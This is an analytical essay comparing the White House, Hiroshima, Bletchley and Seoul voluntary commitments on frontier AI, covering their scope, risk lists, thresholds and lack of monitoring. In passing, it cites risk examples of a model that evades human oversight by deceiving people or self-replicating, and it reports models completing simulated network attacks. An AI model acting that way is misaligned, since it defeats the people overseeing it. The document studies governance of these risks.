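# The G7 Hiroshima AI Process compared with the White House, Bletchley and Seoul commitments on AI

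## The four agreements: who made them, when and in what form

The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of seven large advanced economies in which the European Union also takes part, opened a series of talks on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) in May 2023, called the Hiroshima AI Process. Its best-known product is the Hiroshima Code, a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The code is one of four agreements on advanced AI that governments and companies reached from July 2023 to May 2024. The others are the White House commitments, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul commitments.

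None of the four agreements is legally binding. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures carry no penalties, so a company can decline to join, or join and do only part of what it promised. All four agreements concern what most people in the field now call frontier AI. The companies that signed in Seoul defined the term as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, AGORA archive copy). A model that counts as frontier AI one year may therefore not count the next.

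In the White House and Seoul commitments, companies make promises about their own conduct. In the Hiroshima Code, governments set out what companies and other developers should do, and in the Bletchley Declaration, governments mostly address one another. Companies can therefore be judged on whether they kept their promises only under the White House and Seoul commitments.

| Agreement | Date | Author | Addressee | Participants |
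|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | Companies, at the US government's request | The same companies | 7 companies; 15 from September 2023; 16 from July 2024 |
| Hiroshima Code | 30 October 2023 | The G7 | Organisations developing advanced AI | 7 countries and the EU; no company list at issue |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit | Mainly the governments themselves | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand from October 2024 |
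| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | Companies, at the request of the UK and South Korea | The same companies | 16 companies; 20 from February 2025 |

### From Hiroshima to Washington, May to September 2023

The G7 moved first, but with a modest mandate. In the communiqué of their Hiroshima summit, the G7 leaders asked their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The ministers were to hold their discussions by the end of the year and work with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body for economic policy, and the Global Partnership on AI, a smaller international initiative. The leaders suggested copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as topics. Their paragraph on AI does not mention a code of conduct or the weapons and cyberattack risks that later took up much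 of the Code's first action.

Two months later, on 21 July 2023, the US government announced more concrete voluntary commitments from seven companies. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The document contains eight promises under the headings of safety, security and trust. Under safety, the companies promised to share information about risks and to carry out red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm. Under security, they promised to reward outsiders who report flaws and to protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The four promises under trust cover ways of marking AI-generated content, public reports on what models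 can and cannot do, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which contains the July text, described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The Biden administration also said it would work with allies on an international code of conduct, which the G7 leaders had not included in their May mandate.

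Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration had consulted twenty other governments, including every other G7 country, while developing the commitments, and regarded the commitments as a complement to both the Hiroshima process and the coming British summit. The text the September group signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has a revised line on which models the promises cover. Apple joined last, in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The government never created a way to monitor what the sixteen companies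 did, which Wang and colleagues regard as a key flaw in the design.

The White House commitments are often confused with the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. That order was a legal instrument that, among other things, required leading developers to share safety test results with the federal government. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported. The commitments were the companies' own promises, which a president could not revoke, and Wang and colleagues note that they "were not undone".

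The pressure to keep the commitments did change. For *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all sixteen companies between the 2024 election and the inauguration whether they would keep their promises. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about working with government or about responsible AI, and the article contains no reply from the other seven. Not answering does not mean a company has withdrawn, but three clear answers out of sixteen are weak evidence that the commitments are still in active use. The Trump administration has since set up a voluntary scheme of its own. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes an order of June 2026 that asks companies to submit frontier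 models for government review 30 days before release.

### The Hiroshima Code and the wider G7 package

On 30 October 2023 the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed two documents from their ministers' talks, a set of International Guiding Principles and the Code. The principles are eleven short instructions to organisations developing advanced AI. The Code repeats them almost word for word, calls them actions, and adds between a paragraph and two pages of detail under each. Their subjects include testing for risks before and after release, security, public reporting, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

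The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance". The G7 governments meant organisations to follow its actions while governments worked out more lasting and detailed rules. They also left each jurisdiction free to implement the actions in its own way, which was probably unavoidable because the group included both the EU, which was then negotiating a binding AI law, and the United States, which was relying on company promises.

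The G7 governments wrote the Code and called on organisations to commit to it, but they issued it on 30 October without a list of company signatories, even though several passages contain the phrase "organizations commit to". Anyone developing advanced AI could endorse it, including universities, civil society groups and public bodies. Unlike the White House commitments, the Code should therefore not be counted as a pledge by Google or OpenAI. A company becomes answerable for it only by taking a further step, such as publicly stating its support.

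The digital ministers of the G7 (2023) began to deal with this at an online meeting on 1 December. They welcomed organisations that had already made such statements, and said they planned a website listing those that commit to the Code. They also repeated the promise in the Code to develop tools for monitoring what organisations do. The OECD reporting framework, a public questionnaire launched in February 2025, later filled that role.

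The same ministers endorsed what they called the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, a package with four parts:

- an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, which ministers had welcomed in September;
- the guiding principles;
- the Code;
- joint projects, including an international competition for ways to counter disinformation.

Most of this was already public. The main addition was a wider version of the guiding principles, which applies to everyone involved with advanced AI, including users. It has a twelfth principle, on improving digital literacy and sharing information about new risks. The Code did not change and was still addressed only to developers.

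Both documents can be revised. The G7 called the Code a "living document" and committed to reviewing it as necessary. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reported that the G7 digital ministers discussed the safety of frontier AI on 20 October 2026 and issued a chair's statement, and that a specialist high-level group was among the options.

### The Bletchley Declaration

Two days after the G7 leaders published the Code, a larger and more varied group of governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. They agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the opening day, 1 November. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including all the G7 members as well as China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. The Declaration matters to this comparison mainly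 because China joined it, whereas no Chinese body took part in the White House commitments or the Hiroshima Code.

The Declaration is a joint political statement in continuous prose, with no numbered undertakings. Its purpose was to establish that governments with very different systems saw the same problem. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intentional or accidental. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop safety policies in their own countries, which might differ. They said that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them, but did not require them, to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities. No company signed, and the only date the governments set was for another meeting in 2024.

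Some of the firmer results associated with Bletchley come from other documents. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes a separate agreement on 2 November, in which some of the countries and the companies present backed government-led testing of new models before release. On the same day, countries agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A few days earlier, the seven companies that had signed in Washington in July had published their safety policies. The summary also records that several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing.

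The Declaration has no end date, and New Zealand joined it on 23 October 2024. Governments have continued to issue similar statements. The most recent is the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November. In it, the governments reaffirm a "common responsibility" for building advanced AI that is safe, secure and widely available.

### The Seoul commitments and the documents around them

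Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024 at the second summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted together. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and xAI from the United States.

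The companies affirmed a list of existing good practices that closely follows the eight White House promises. Each also made a new promise to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The framework must include thresholds, the levels of risk that the company would consider intolerable without further safeguards. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below these thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. The companies kept the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the change publicly.

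They also accepted a deadline, the next summit in France. That makes the Seoul commitments the easiest of the four to check, at least on whether a document exists. In the UK government's release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, ministers said the commitments built on the White House promises, the Hiroshima Code and the agreements with companies at Bletchley. Bengio welcomed them in the same release but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

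Governments issued their own texts in Seoul, which are easily mistaken for the company commitments. The Seoul Declaration, also of 21 May, came from the leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. In the text reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders support putting the Hiroshima Code into practice but only "note" the new company commitments. An annexed Statement of Intent set out their ambition for an international network on AI safety research. The network would build on the AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study and test advanced models.

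A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which risks from frontier AI become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. Compared with Bletchley, Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories, while Brazil, Ireland and China were missing. Chinese officials had attended, however, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that China engaged in the discussions.

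On 7 February 2025 the UK government added four companies to its list of Seoul signatories. MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. They brought the total to twenty, the number that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still gave in December 2025. The four had only days to publish a safety framework, because the deadline was the summit in France.

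## What the wording shows about influence

The G7 published the Hiroshima Code in October 2023, three months after the White House commitments. Each of the eight American commitments has a counterpart among the Code's eleven actions, although the G7 put them in a different order and usually wrote more about each one.

| White House commitment | Hiroshima action | What the G7 added |
|---|---|---|
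| 1. Red-teaming | 1. Identifying and reducing risks | More dangers to test for; tests at several points in a system's life |
| 2. Sharing information on risks | 4. Sharing information and reporting incidents | Sharing with the public; protection of intellectual property |
| 3. Protecting unreleased model weights | 6. Security controls | Physical security; algorithms, servers and datasets |
| 4. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2. Dealing with flaws and misuse after release | Monitoring; records of reported incidents |
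| 5. Marking AI-generated sound and images | 7. Marking AI-generated content | Other kinds of content; notices that a user is dealing with an AI system |
| 6. Public reports on capabilities and limits | 3. The same | Risks to human rights; keeping reports up to date |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 8. Research on societal, safety and security risks | Democratic values, disinformation, environmental impact |
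| 8. AI for "society's greatest challenges" | 9. AI for "the world's greatest challenges" | The UN Sustainable Development Goals |
| None | 5. Published risk management policies | The whole action |
| None | 10. International technical standards | The whole action |
| None | 11. Data quality, personal data and intellectual property | The whole action |

The last three actions have no commitment of their own in the US list, but most of their ideas appear there in passing. In July the companies had already agreed to disclose their safety procedures in reports on new models, to work with standards bodies on ways of marking content, and to advance privacy. The G7 gave each of these subjects a separate action. The US text does not cover copyright, which had been on the G7 leaders' own list of topics since May, so the US commitments probably did not influence this part of the Code.

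### Sentences that the G7 reused

Shared topics are weak evidence of borrowing, since almost anyone writing rules for AI developers in 2023 would have thought of testing and security, but shared wording is much better evidence. In both the White House and G7 texts, developers are to examine how their models could help with cyberattacks. Both texts then add the same reservation, that such capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications" and might belong in a system.

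Both texts also call for a "robust insider threat detection program", matching the protection companies give their "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". Both suggest "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for outsiders who report weaknesses. In both, the marks on AI-generated content are to carry "an identifier of the service or model" behind it, but do not have to reveal who the user was.

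Some small differences look like edits. In the US text, companies are to "incent" the disclosure of weaknesses, and the G7 changed the verb to "incentivize". In the Code, the G7 also removed the comma after "design" from the US phrase "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use".

Copying would also explain why the Code uses the phrase "organizations commit to" even though it has no signatories, since the White House text is a list of things that companies commit to. One passage in the Code, a request for research on making AI systems easier to interpret and harder to misuse, still begins "Organizations making these commitments". It comes near the end of the first item, as does the equivalent US passage.

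The G7 made its most important changes to the list of dangers that testers should look for. The US list included biological, chemical and radiological risks, and models that copy themselves. The G7 added nuclear risks, models that train other models, interference with critical infrastructure, threats to democratic values, and a single event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city or field of activity. In several places it kept the American sentence and inserted new words, as one would expect if negotiators had worked from an existing draft.

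The G7 also weakened some of what it borrowed. In July the companies had committed to setting up bounty programmes for AI systems or adding AI to their existing ones. The G7 only encouraged organisations to consider helping outsiders to report problems, and gave bounties as one example. It dropped the American restriction of content marking to sound and images, but added the condition "where technically feasible". Comparing only the shared phrases would therefore overstate how much of the American undertaking the G7 had adopted.

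### What is known about the drafting

The dates make it very likely that the Code took the wording from the White House commitments. The US government also wanted an international code, and the other G7 governments already knew the commitments from US consultations.

Inflection AI, which signed the White House commitments in July, also saw the connection. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, which the company wrote for the day the Code was published, describes the Code as building on "existing commitments, like those made at the White House in July". Inflection expected the Code to extend those commitments beyond the United States, and it declared its support for all eleven actions. Its statement is useful evidence because the company knew the American text well. But Inflection had an interest in presenting the two documents as one set of rules, and it did not describe any of the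 negotiations.

None of these sources names the people who wrote the Code or explains how they worked between July and October. US officials may have offered the July text as a first draft, which the other governments then amended. Or some of the phrases may have begun with other G7 governments, entered the White House text during the earlier consultations, and come back to the G7 in the autumn. The first explanation is simpler and fits the pattern of insertions well, but the wording alone is not enough to confirm it.

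I think the Code was drafted with the American text, or something very close to it, at hand, because the similarity in wording would be hard to explain by chance. The wording is not evidence of whether the other governments accepted those sentences out of conviction or to save time, or that any company changed its behaviour.

### From Washington and Hiroshima to Seoul

In the preamble to the Seoul commitments, the companies affirm a list of "current best practices". In the AGORA copy, that list contains all eight White House headings in their original order, some almost unchanged. For example, the item on model weights repeats the White House phrase "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". Seven US companies had offered these practices as new promises, and within ten months a much more international group was using them as its starting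 point.

British ministers said at the time that the Seoul commitments also built on the Hiroshima Code, but the preamble offers little support for this. It lists its items in the same order as the White House commitments, and like them restricts content marking to "audio or visual content". It omits the three actions that the G7 added. Only the last item suggests a link to the Code. There, the companies promise to help address "the world's greatest challenges", which is the Code's wording, while the White House heading has "society's". This is weak evidence, because leaders used the same phrase in the Seoul Declaration that day and it is common in diplomatic writing.

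A phrase in the numbered commitments after the preamble may also come from Hiroshima. The companies promise to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", wording that recurs throughout the Code but does not occur in the July text. Governments had also used it at Bletchley, however, so Hiroshima cannot be identified as the source. In substance, the closest link is action 5 of the Code, under which organisations publish their risk management policies. A Seoul safety framework is a narrower and more demanding document of the same kind, although the Seoul drafters described it in different words.

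Hiroshima's influence is much easier to see in what governments agreed at Seoul. The Seoul Declaration, as reproduced by the Australian Government, gives the Code's full name but does not connect it with the company commitments. It also acknowledges the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the process. Akinai reports that the group began in May 2024, the month of the summit, and had grown to 69 countries and the European Union by August 2026.

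This attention to Hiroshima is not surprising, as eight of the eleven signatories of the Seoul Declaration were the G7 countries and the EU. The larger group of ministers who met the next day did not name the Code, but their examples of the world's greatest challenges include climate change, global health and education, the three examples in action 9 of the Code.

### Bletchley and the origin of safety frameworks

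The Bletchley Declaration notes only that cooperation on "common principles and codes of conduct" may be relevant, and does not name the new Code. The wording may be so general because the governments at Bletchley included China, India and Brazil, which had taken no part in writing the Code.

Another passage in the Bletchley Declaration is more clearly connected to the Seoul commitments. In it, the governments encouraged developers to be open about their "plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". Six months later in Seoul, companies promised safety frameworks that would cover all three tasks. The UK government described these frameworks in similar words, as documents on how developers would measure risks.

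The idea of a frontier safety policy predates Bletchley. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, says it introduced the concept in 2023, and the first such policy followed that September. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, welcomed the call for openness and then discussed the safety policies that leading companies had just released. The governments were probably encouraging an existing practice, which the Seoul commitments then spread to many more companies. A search for copied sentences would miss this influence because it spread as an idea rather than as shared wording.

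### Safety frameworks in European and Californian rules

By the end of 2025, safety frameworks had acquired a legal role in two places. One is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the passage METR quotes, signatories define tiers of risk for each serious danger they identify. The tiers must be measurable and expressed in terms of what a model can do, though signatories may add other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached.

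Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, in which the companies also listed capabilities and estimates of risk as possible ways to define a threshold, and agreed that it should be possible to check whether a model had crossed one. The requirement for a tier that the model has not reached goes further, because it ensures that a company always has another threshold to watch for.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, though the developers still choose those thresholds. A company that ignores its own framework breaks California law, whereas the Seoul commitments are voluntary.

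Neither passage mentions Seoul or borrows long stretches of wording, as the Hiroshima Code does. Lawmakers could also have learned about safety frameworks directly from the companies that had published them. The two sets of rules can reasonably be called successors to the Seoul commitments in the sense that they use the same instrument, but the quoted provisions do not show that their drafters took it from Seoul.

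### The G7 statement and the Paris declaration of 2026

Two statements from the autumn of 2026 explicitly draw on earlier agreements. France, which held the G7 presidency, issued a chair's statement after the digital ministers met on 20 October. Akinai reports that the ministers looked for ways to strengthen their cooperation, building on the Hiroshima process and a ministerial declaration from May. They discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before and during a model's release on the market. This wording closely follows action 1.

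The ministers also wanted a more coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. They preferred to draw on existing work, including the OECD reporting framework, an international network on AI measurement and the main standards bodies. Akinai sees this choice as an advantage for Japan, because a new institution would have reopened the question of who designs and leads it. The United States took part in the meeting, although governments do not each have to sign a chair's statement.

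The Paris declaration followed on 9 November, after a meeting hosted by President Macron. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names "the Hiroshima process" and the "Frontier Safety Commitments of the Seoul AI Summit" among the efforts that laid the groundwork for cooperation. It also names a G7 meeting on AI at Evian, a UN Security Council meeting in September and an appeal for control of frontier models. The White House commitments and the Bletchley Declaration are not on the list.

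Signatories of the Paris Call promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks". Developers commit, much as they did in 2023, to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to being able to shut models down, even during training. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it is too weak.

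The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada first listed six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and noted that the declaration was open to others. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Of these, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had also signed the Seoul commitments. Google and Meta, which had signed both the White House and Seoul commitments, are not on the list.

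According to the Dutch list, four of the G7 countries had signed, and Germany, Italy and the United States had not. Stanciuc reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had joined the discussions. Japan's position is less certain, because Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had called for closer cooperation at the meeting but had not signed the final document. The Dutch list is an official record and probably the better guide, since press reports were still giving the original six countries on the evening of 10 November. If it is right, Japan, which began the Hiroshima process, has endorsed the declaration that builds on it, but the United States, which supplied much of the Code's wording, has not.

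## Where the agreements differ: scope, risks, thresholds and accountability

### Scope

The G7 reused many sentences from the American commitments but applied them to a different set of models. In the July 2023 White House text, any promise that mentions particular models applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. This limit applies to the promises on red-teaming, model weights, bounties, content marking and public reports, but not to those on information sharing, research and society's greatest challenges, which do not mention particular models.

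Within days, Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out this gap in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). He noted that the commitments would not apply to a new system that was only as capable as GPT-4, and apparently not to narrow-purpose systems either. A company that matched the leading model could therefore release its own untested without breaking the commitments. How long this gap lasted depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, almost every leading model since then is in scope, because it is stronger than GPT-4. If the frontier moves with each release, only a model more capable than all earlier ones is in scope. The list of named models supports the fixed date, but the wording allows either reading.

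The White House text for the companies that joined in September sets a different threshold. Its promises apply to a model more powerful than the best one the same company has already made. This brought in companies that might never have passed the industry frontier, but it leaves out a leading company's smaller models, even if they are stronger than anything a competitor sells. The September text also has a softer testing promise, which covers the listed risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Wang and colleagues treat the new scope as a change to the commitments as a whole, though the September text contains nothing on whether the first seven companies accepted it.

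The Hiroshima Code is for organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", but the G7 set no criterion for which systems qualify and left that decision to the organisations. The Code applies at every stage from design to use, whereas the White House red-teaming commitment concerns major public releases.

At Bletchley and Seoul, governments and companies defined frontier AI in almost the same way, as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This definition includes models from a company that has only caught up with the leaders. The UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration also includes some narrow AI with harmful capabilities. The Seoul companies left narrow AI out, so their commitments would not cover a specialised tool for designing proteins or viruses, however dangerous it was.

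### Risks

The Hiroshima Code has the longest list of risks. When developers test a system, they should consider bias, privacy, disinformation and threats to human rights as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Under later actions in the Code, they should also protect copyright and children's interests and manage environmental effects. Because they do all this "as appropriate" and in proportion to the risk, two developers could both follow the Code but spend most of their effort on quite different dangers.

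A Seoul safety framework covers only severe risks, but the companies did not list these. The preamble includes research on societal risks among its best practices. The ministers who met the next day gave two examples of a severe risk in their statement, according to the Australian Government's copy: a model that meaningfully helps non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

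The companies could choose which risks to cover, and their choices differed. METR compared twelve published frameworks in December 2025 and found that biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common subjects. Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Cohere concentrates on risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

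The governments at Bletchley attributed the danger to deliberate misuse and unintended "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned of catastrophic harm in this context. Loss of control is much less prominent in the other agreements. The American and G7 lists include particular signs of it, such as models that copy themselves, and the Seoul companies did not mention it.

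### Thresholds and the duty to stop

Only the Seoul commitments contain a procedure that can end with a company abandoning a model. In the AGORA copy it takes up paragraphs I to V:

1. The company assesses the model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, how people will use it and how well the safeguards work, and it should take account of outside tests where appropriate.
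2. It sets thresholds for intolerable risk, explains how it chose them and gives examples of situations that would cross them. It then monitors how close each model is. Trusted outsiders should contribute, including the company's home government where appropriate.
3. It explains how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour or securing its weights.
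4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve this, it must not develop or deploy the model "at all".
5. It keeps investing in better assessments, thresholds and safeguards, and checks that existing safeguards are still adequate.

The test in step 4 is the risk that remains after safeguards, not the model's ability alone. A model could contain extensive knowledge about weapons and still be acceptable if users could not access that knowledge. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the promise not to develop or deploy "a strong pre-commitment", because it puts preventing an emergency ahead of commercial pressure. Although the wording is strong, the promise's strictness depends on the company's own judgement of whether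 the remaining risk is low enough.

The G7's prohibition is wider than Seoul's but has no procedure for applying it. The G7 said organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", and called such systems "not acceptable". Read literally, this rules out some systems that Seoul allows, since a system can damage democracy without posing what a company would call a severe risk. However, the G7 did not define "substantial" or ask developers to fix a limit in advance, so a developer could see worrying test results and then decide that the risk was not substantial.

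Neither the White House commitments nor the Bletchley Declaration has a halt clause. The White House preamble refers to a duty to make products safe before the public gets them, and companies promise to report the results of tests of a model's "fitness for deployment". Neither passage gives grounds for holding a model back. A company could find a serious danger, report it, release the model and still keep all eight promises. Companies that joined the Paris Call in 2026 promised to be able to shut models down, but that promise does not establish when they would do so.

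### Publication, monitoring and duration

| Agreement | What developers publish | Outside monitoring | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | A report on each significant new model in scope | None | Until regulations cover substantially the same issues |
| Hiroshima Code | A report on each significant release, kept up to date; risk management policies | The G7 promised to propose monitoring tools | No end date; the G7 reviews the text as necessary |
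| Bletchley Declaration | Nothing required; governments encourage openness about plans | None | No end date |
| Seoul commitments | A safety framework, and information on how the company applies it | None; companies explain the role of outsiders, "if at all" | No end date; companies may change their approach if they explain why |

An outsider needs both the reports and the frameworks to judge whether a company acted properly. A report under the White House or Hiroshima commitments shows how one model performed in its tests, and a framework under the Seoul commitments shows which results would have prevented its release.

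Companies can withhold some of this information. The White House signatories need not publish findings on dangerous capabilities if doing so would be irresponsible. The Seoul signatories may also withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm of disclosure would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still give more detail to trusted parties such as their home governments. This is a useful addition, but the public cannot see whether it happens.

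Monitoring is the weakest part of all four agreements. Fist argued in July 2023 that the White House commitments needed a way for companies to prove they had met them, especially on security, where a measure can exist on paper and still be inadequate. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments did not provide one. They promised to set up internal governance and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks and compliance. A company that involves no outsiders can therefore keep the second promise by saying so. Only the G7 governments undertook to develop monitoring tools.

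### Who made which promises

Ten companies are on both the White House and Seoul lists, counting Nvidia, which joined Seoul later. They have promised both to report on new models and to set thresholds. Six White House signatories (Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability) are not on the Seoul list, so they have made no promise under either agreement to hold back a dangerous model.

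The other ten Seoul companies never signed the White House text, and eight of them come from China, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea or France. The Seoul commitments extended the idea of a halt clause to these companies, which the US government had not reached. The companies may interpret the clause differently because, under the commitments, each should set its thresholds with input from its own government where appropriate, and in line with the international agreements its government has joined. Zhipu.ai would consult the Chinese government, and Mistral AI would consult the French government.

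The overlap among American companies has since grown. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a new set of voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026. All six are on the Seoul list, and all but xAI made the 2023 White House commitments.

### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose a company trains a model as capable as the best on the market. In tests before release, the model gives someone with basic scientific training real help in making a known biological weapon.

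Under the July 2023 White House text, the company may have no obligations for this model, because it does not exceed the frontier. The commitments do apply if the frontier is fixed at July 2023, or if the company signed in September and this is its best model so far. The company must then test for biological risks, protect the weights before release, and report its findings as far as it responsibly can. After that, it may release the model and even publish the weights, which Paul Scharre of CNAS called "a gaping hole", since other people can then remove the safeguards. He noted that an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2 had appeared online within a day of its release.

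The Hiroshima Code covers the most advanced AI models, and its list of risks includes biological weapons. Developers should reduce these risks, share information about them, publish their evaluations and watch for misuse after release. If the risk from a model is still substantial, they should not deploy it. Each developer decides whether the risk is substantial, and one that never endorsed the Code breaks no promise by deploying the model anyway.

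The model also fits the Bletchley definition, and biotechnology was one of the governments' main concerns, but the Declaration gives the company nothing specific to do. The separate agreement on testing is more relevant. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that took part.

The Seoul commitments cover the model, and the company has to compare the test results with its own threshold, so the outcome depends on the company. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of three companies' thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level begins when a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. This model would reach that level, so OpenAI could not release it until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. Google DeepMind's threshold requires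 the help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", so the company would also need to estimate the damage. Anthropic's lower threshold, like OpenAI's, concerns help to people with basic technical backgrounds, but the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

Other companies measure something else, such as how often a model refuses. In the version of its policy that METR quotes, xAI would deploy a model if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model with dangerous knowledge could pass that test by refusing to answer. Every Seoul signatory should reach the same result only when no safeguard can bring the risk below its threshold. The company then must not release the model or continue developing it, which none of the other three agreements clearly requires.

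### The objection to self-set thresholds

Each company writes its own thresholds, so it could meet the Seoul commitments by choosing limits that its models are unlikely to reach or that nobody can check. Anterola and colleagues argue that companies have set thresholds ad hoc and often rely on private tests. A company with strict limits then comes under pressure from competitors with looser ones. One of the four researchers works at CeSIA, the French group that criticised the Paris Call as too weak, so a preference for common limits is unsurprising, but their examples are persuasive.

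In April 2026, two companies had models that could carry out a complete simulated attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI classed its model as High for cyber risk, which triggered extra safeguards and a programme of restricted access. Anthropic's more capable model triggered no such requirements because the company's framework had no cyber threshold. An earlier version of the framework had put off defining one, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic may still have taken precautions, but no published threshold obliged it to.

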